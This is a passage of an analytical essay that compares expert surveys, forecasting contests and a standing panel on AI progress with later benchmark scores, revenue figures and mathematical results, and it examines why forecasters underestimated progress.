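His other evidence is stronger. Researchers had given dates by which they thought each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance of being achieved. Eight were achieved before those dates, compared with the three or so expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Some had been achieved before the survey itself. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. Respondents may have missed such cases because people don't expect a survey to ask about things that have already happened, but they also put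 five more milestones four to ten years away that were met by ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey closed. The correlation between the order in which they expected the tasks to be achieved and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. They give easy tasks about three years, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. *Platt's law*, the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away, describes an extreme version of this habit. Between 2016 and 2022 the median milestone date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if people had kept the same waiting times. The habit produced good forecasts in 2016, when the middling tasks really were five to ten years away, but by 2022 those tasks were months away or already done.

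The good score from 2016 is more likely to have been partly luck than a sign that the 2022 respondents were worse forecasters. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the two groups could have differed in skill. But they came from the same two conferences, answered the same questions, and responded at a similar rate.

### The 2019 survey and the December 2024 round

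Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) took part. The respondents' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060, almost the same date as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022. The agreement is encouraging, but the surveys are only loosely comparable. As AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, and small changes in wording have moved these dates by decades.

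The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, three years after the original survey. A team member says in a comment on *2022 ai expert survey results* that these people got exactly the same questions as before. Their pooled HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In mathematics, the respondents expected progress to take longer than it did. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published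 an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in the same month as the survey results, 28 years before that date.

The 2023 respondents had put the same milestone 27 years away, or around 2050. The expected date therefore seems to have moved later during 2024, the year Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A wait of about thirty years fits Platt's law. The 2054 figure may rest on fewer forecasts than the size of the survey implies, perhaps 150 if AI Impacts divided up the tasks as it did in 2023, when each task had about 250.

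Researchers also seem to have misjudged work close to their own. When the 2023 respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers). People who know a job well can list what makes it hard, which may be why they expect it to be automated late.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This finding is less useful for comparing forecasts with what happened, because it is a view about policy that no later event can prove right or wrong.

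### Objections to the surveys

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered the survey. If they were unusually excited or worried about AI, the forecast dates could be too early. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

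AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations at 69%. People who had done their first degree in Asia took part at 84%, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the pooled date slightly earlier, though critics usually suspect the opposite. The comparison can't rule out differences of opinion unrelated to gender, seniority or region. But selection would have to be very strong to affect the forecasts as much as question wording does.

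A more serious objection is that the respondents had given the subject little thought. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, and the survey takes about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues cite the 7.6% as evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that most of the answers are quick guesses by people whose expertise is in something else. AI Impacts shows that the respondents who had thought least about the social effects of such machines gave the same median risk of human extinction, 5%, as everyone else. That answers a worry about bias in the risk figures, but it doesn't make the predicted dates more accurate.

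Grace and colleagues accept the third objection, inconsistency, almost entirely. They write that if unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the pooled forecasts are probably not an accurate guide. They still defend the surveys because averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, and because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, so they may as well hear from people who know the technology. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. A change of wording shifts thousands of answers in the same direction, as does a shared habit of predicting that hard problems will be solved in thirty years, and a larger sample corrects neither.

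## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

The researchers in those surveys spent a few minutes estimating dates that were mostly decades away. Forecasting contests ask for figures that anyone can look up within a few years, and they reward the people who come closest with money or a place on a leaderboard. This section covers three contests and one researcher's published forecasts about AI since 2021. In the first two contests, forecasters expected far too little progress. In 2025 they came much closer, though partly by luck.

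### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. One of the other two used video, and the other used images altered to mislead the system. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each forecasting question had a $5,000 prize pool.

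In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 68%. They had given scores that high very little probability, and had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. Progress on the altered images, however, was somewhat slower than they expected.

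Google's model Minerva set the 50.3% record on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no weight to a sudden jump. This was partly excusable because few models had attempted MATH and accuracy had been rising very slowly as models grew. But one commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that with so little data, they should have spread their probabilities more widely. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

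Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have affected the MMLU forecasts. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would almost certainly still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, which used software without the limit. Its members placed 50.3%, the MATH score reached in 2022, at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

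Most AI researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly aggressive when he first saw them, and at least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. These are recollections, though, and nobody recorded the researchers' forecasts in advance.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a little better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%,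 although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods that already existed at the time would have scored 74.2%.

He also checked his reasoning. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He had forgotten that bigger models would also be trained on more data. Both 2023 records were set with GPT-4, and one participant in the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

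Sarma and colleagues say the experiment showed that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress from 2021 to 2023. That is true of the 2022 results. In 2023, it is also true of Hypermind's MMLU forecast, but not of Metaculus or Steinhardt, whose errors were small and went in both directions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of these were known.

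The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuALITY. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The Brier scores in this table treat each group as a single forecaster.

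| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both averages are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but that comparison is unfair for the three test scores. If the figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives an average Brier score of one third. On those three questions the experts scored 0.50 and the superforecasters 0.77, so both were too pessimistic, the superforecasters much more so. The olympiad question needs no such correction. Its result favours the experts' view over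 the superforecasters' by nearly four to one, although the experts also thought a gold medal very unlikely.

The tournament was under way when Minerva raised the MATH record to 50%. Many superforecasters missed this at first, and as a group they initially put only a 5% chance on a 2024 score above 55%. They raised their forecasts in the final round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The increase was still too small, perhaps because people treated Minerva's result as news about one benchmark. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that Metaculus' expected date for an olympiad gold had hardly moved.

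In 2023, a year before the first benchmark questions closed, Steinhardt ranked the tournament's experts above its superforecasters. He based this on a comparison of their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones on Metaculus. Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. The newer forecasts could also have been wrong, but the outcomes supported his ranking.

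The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are included. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that the experts expected faster technical change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology:

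| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic here, and the experts more so. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology, not because they understood AI better, but two fields are too few to tell.

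Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. On AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have worked terribly. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The medians probably beat the no-change method, though the evidence is weak, and they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Expertise or forecasting skill did help, since a comparison group of educated members of the public would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

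The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because there were only 38 questions and few were about AI, but it means that nobody can yet use the tournament to argue that the more worried or the less worried participants are better forecasters. The next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Since 2025, the institute has also used a standing panel to put shorter-term questions about AI to superforecasters and experts.

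### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey were a very different group. AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter, social media and personal networks, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked for the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as the revenue and public-concern figures discussed earlier. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The figures here are from Epoch AI:

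| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
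| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because hundreds of people were forecasting the same five results. It is still a big change from 2022, when the MATH and MMLU scores fell in the far tails of the forecasts. For revenue, two in five ranges missed the outcome.

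Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested two of the strongest models. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome upwards from 66.3% after publication, and its count of successful ranges may use the older figure.

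The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of lucky timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which it said scored about 24% on the benchmark, up from 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was below 24%, so a year's expected progress had arrived within weeks. Forecasts made afterwards were slightly too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about a third of the respondents answered before the announcement and two-thirds after. The two groups' errors offset each other, and the combined forecast was 40%, almost exactly the right answer.

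Three of the survey's forecasts missed in the direction that errors in their starting figures would produce. For Cybench, the organisers gave the current best score as 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, and the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4. Starting from the true figure, that gives $22 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still well short.

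Many respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified because they started from o3's reported 71.7%. AI Digest later said that this score was the best of five attempts and did not count under the survey's rules. The best single-attempt score was about 62%. Adding the 16 points of progress they had expected gives 78%, slightly below the actual 80.9%. This calculation is rough, because people don't simply add a fixed amount to whatever figure they see, but it suggests that respondents' sense of the pace of progress was more accurate than some of their forecasts.

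People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, remarked that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI was on course for the respondents' median date of 2030. The qualifier is needed because both groups forecast about equally well, so their accuracy is not evidence for either date.

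One ruling considerably changed the group's score on the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. After OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, AI Digest expected to leave the question on chemical, biological and similar weapons unresolved. The final ruling was that the rating had gone up, which worsened the group's Brier score for the risk ratings from 0.14 to 0.26.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

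SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the respondents overestimated AI scores, and a known defect in the scoring could explain why. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the code and a description of a bug and writes a repair, and a program then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. In one case the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

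That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A forecast of 88% could not then have come true, and the actual score of 80.9% would have been close to the maximum.

But AI systems do solve faulty problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently from their training data. If the 31 are all among the 82, a model that remembered as much as GPT-5.2 could in principle have reached 90%. Epoch AI had already noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had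 run.

The clearest evidence against a ceiling came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, as a commenter on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* noted. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8% two months earlier. To get 93.9%, the new model must have solved at least 50 of the 82 faulty problems. Memorisation could explain some of this, but *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, reports that the improvement remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised. The forecast of 88% was therefore little more than three months late.

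Faulty tests probably slowed progress near the top, since a system has to guess or remember what they demand, but they can't fully explain why the survey's forecast was too high. The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast published in 2025, was also too high on this benchmark. It predicted 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That score was nine points below even the supposed ceiling. A misleading starting figure explains the survey's error at least as well as faulty tests do, and chance may have played a part.

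Estimates of the fault rate also differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which would leave room for scores of 90% or more, though Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Such faults can make a score understate how many bugs a system can fix. The tests can also be too lenient, so a score can overstate how much of a system's work people would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

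OpenAI advised other companies to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken as well. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, so subtracting the fault rate from 100% doesn't give a reliable ceiling for this benchmark either.

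### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She was too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion. These errors are the reverse of what people usually expect. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the coming year, including the 24-hour time horizon described earlier, combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies (with an 80th percentile of $300 billion), and 2% of Americans naming technology as the top problem.

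After 50 days, Cotra judged the time-horizon forecast much too low. In January the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. By 5 March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours.

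The horizon had to double about every five months to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of December, and about every two and a half months to reach 100 hours. The pace reported in November was one doubling every 3.6 months, which gives about 44 hours at the end of the year. If that holds, Cotra's original forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two and her revision was too high by a little more than two. She had good reasons to revise, but one impressive model may have led her to raise her forecast too much, much as o3 did with the respondents who forecast FrontierMath.

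She also named ten tasks, five that she thought about 80% likely to be within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and five that she put at about 20%. In August she reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Field | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
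| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

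AI had progressed fastest in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the July olympiad, and AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra thought the journal task had been "beaten in spirit", but others doubted that an AI system could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year. A generous count gives four by mid-August, when 60% of the period had passed, which is about a third faster than an even pace. A strict count gives only the two marked "done", which is slower than an even pace. Her estimate depends on how she judged the doubtful cases, and she was grading her own forecasts. She also warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

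Cotra gave low probabilities to much larger changes, including a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. In August she declined to raise these probabilities just because the smaller milestones seemed to be arriving early.

AI Digest's new survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. No interim results appear to be public as of early December.

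### Why the 2025 forecasts came closer

Forecasts improved even though AI progress did not slow down. OSWorld scores rose by 48 percentage points during 2025, more than the 43 points that MATH scores rose in the first year of Steinhardt's contest. A fairer way to compare the forecasts is by the share of the actual rise that the median forecast predicted, which in 2022 was 13% for MATH and 55% for MMLU. For the 2025 benchmarks that people underestimated, it was 57% for Cybench, 74% for OSWorld, 94% for RE-Bench and 98% for FrontierMath. Most of the 2025 forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but the Cybench forecast was about as poor as the one for MMLU.

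Better information explains part of the improvement. In 2021 the only MATH results available were from GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the end of 2024 forecasters had repeatedly seen AI systems go from failing a benchmark to doing well on it. Those who gave reasons for high forecasts often mentioned how quickly scores climb once they start to rise. Forecasters also knew that companies were training models specifically to do well on some of these tests.

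Forecasters' accuracy also depended partly on lucky timing. Scores on FrontierMath jumped much as they had on MATH, and people who answered before o3 appeared failed to predict the jump, just as Hypermind's forecasters had failed to predict Minerva's. But o3 appeared while the AI Digest survey was still open, so most respondents could take it into account, whereas Minerva appeared nine months after Steinhardt's contest had closed to new entries.

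The forecasters also differed. Hypermind drew on generalists, while AI Digest attracted people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Such a group will look skilful in a year of fast progress whether or not it is. The same expectation can also make forecasts too high, as they were for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, which limits how far too low a forecast can be. Revenue and time horizons have no such limit, and even AI Digest's forecasters, and Cotra after them, underestimated these the most.

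No fixed group has entered all these contests, so any change in accuracy could reflect learning or a change of participants. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the same people kept taking part, their scores would show whether they had improved.

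## A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

Unlike those contests, which each drew different people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years, repeating old questions starting in the second year. By July 2026 it had completed ten survey rounds, called waves, on subjects ranging from mathematics benchmarks to cybercrime and global catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the institute, covers the rounds on cybercrime and global catastrophe.

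### Who sits on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people a government would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute.

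Only about 7% of the 4,013 experts on the institute's main lists took part, and only 3.5% of those from industry. In the first wave, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of the group the institute wanted to represent. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the target group. The researchers weighted the answers so that respondents matched the target group on these and other traits, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as whether an economist who declined was too busy or thought AI forecasts were silly.

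The panellists put in more effort than most survey respondents. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts' survey takes, and superforecasters spent 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and superforecasters receive half that. All of them explain their forecasts in writing and can win prizes for accuracy.

For quantities, panellists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The institute scores each of these with a rule that rewards honesty in the same way as the Brier score. If *q* is the forecast for percentile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is

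τ × (y − q) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is lower

For a 25th-percentile forecast, the penalty is 0.75 if the forecast is one unit too high and 0.25 if it is one unit too low. Panellists therefore do best by giving the figure they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps the institute tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. AI Impacts could rarely do this, since few of its respondents answered more than one round. The panelists also answer both short-term and long-term questions, so the institute can eventually check whether the people who were right about 2026 hold unusual views about 2040. However, some people drop out, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between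 the second and third.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves, and the four kinds of expert differed little from one another. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts that clearly measured AI progress and found that the public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%. The typical gap was modest, and a randomly chosen expert would have a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

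The table gives group medians. The LiveCodeBench Pro figures come from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the time horizons come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Quantity | Experts | Other groups | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | Public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
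| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | – | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| The same score by the end of 2030 | 33% | A quarter of superforecasters said 60% or more | As above |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | Public 10% | About 4% in November 2024 |
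| Private investment in AI worldwide in 2030 | $260 billion | – | $130 billion in 2024 |

The experts expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, but it reached that level more than four years earlier. When they answered in mid-2025, the background notes gave the best score as 19%, so their forecast implied an average gain of about 0.8 points a month. The score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and rose by an average of about 4.4 points a month from April 2025 to September 2026. The public's forecast was even lower than the experts'. The 23% of experts who expected a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030 were right, and the score reached that level four years before then.

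LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of hard programming problems. The experts' median forecast for the best score by the end of 2030 was 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it within weeks of the survey closing. That score came from only 15 problems, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. As a reader commented under the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, but a model that could solve a fifth of all such problems would get five or more of 15 right about one time in six. However, forecasters were asked for the best score by a given date, so a lucky result still counts, and they should have allowed for many models each having a chance at one.

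METR published the 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the Wave 8 survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. So most of the growth the panel expected by December had happened by early May, and the horizon had already passed the public's median. If the 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported for the 50% horizon in November, it passed the experts' and superforecasters' medians before the end of May and is now about 12 hours.

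The other two forecasts can't be scored yet. For work hours, the panellists saw a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the same study put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecast of 18% is nine times the figure they saw, or 16 points above it. Starting from the midpoint instead, they would have forecast 37% if they were thinking in multiples, or 20% if they were thinking in points gained. The investment series leaves out listed companies and what firms spend on their own research and data centres, so it may miss much of the money going into AI.

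The record on capability therefore fits the writer Benjamin Todd's view that almost everyone underestimated AI. Murphy and colleagues stress that the panel was still much more cautious than the people running AI companies. Some of those leaders' claims were too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but AI systems that fail at ordinary office work a year after that date don't fit that description. In mathematics, however, a company head's forecast was much closer than the median expert's.

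### Solving a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 10% or less by 2030 and another quarter giving 50% or more.

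AI solved two of the problems within about fourteen months. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala used in 2012 as their example of a problem that needs a new idea. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

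If the panel's probabilities rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, they reached 50% in about 2037. That is about eleven years later than the actual date, but much closer to it than the 2054 implied by researchers' answers to a December 2024 survey.

The panellists who gave low probabilities mostly argued that these problems need new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One specialist wrote that the novel results AI did produce would be very easy for top mathematicians. Others thought progress would require an entirely new kind of AI system. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against this argument, though slightly weaker than the headlines suggest, because a mathematician also worked on the Riemann proof. According to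 MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started the search in an easier setting and then steered it towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He also says that Claude made a key suggestion in the later part of the proof. Claude therefore supplied at least one important idea, and the panel's question required only substantial help.

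Low forecasters also pointed to the past rate of success, one problem out of seven in 25 years. Only people were working on the problems then, so that rate was a poor guide once AI could contribute. Some noted that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and that winning a medal at a school olympiad is very different from solving a problem that can take up a whole career. Both points were true, but they described what AI could do in August 2025, whereas the forecast was about what it would do later. One panellist doubted that developers could train a model beyond human level, because training needs problems whose solutions can be scored. High forecasters thought mathematics was unusually well suited to such training, because its results can be verified.

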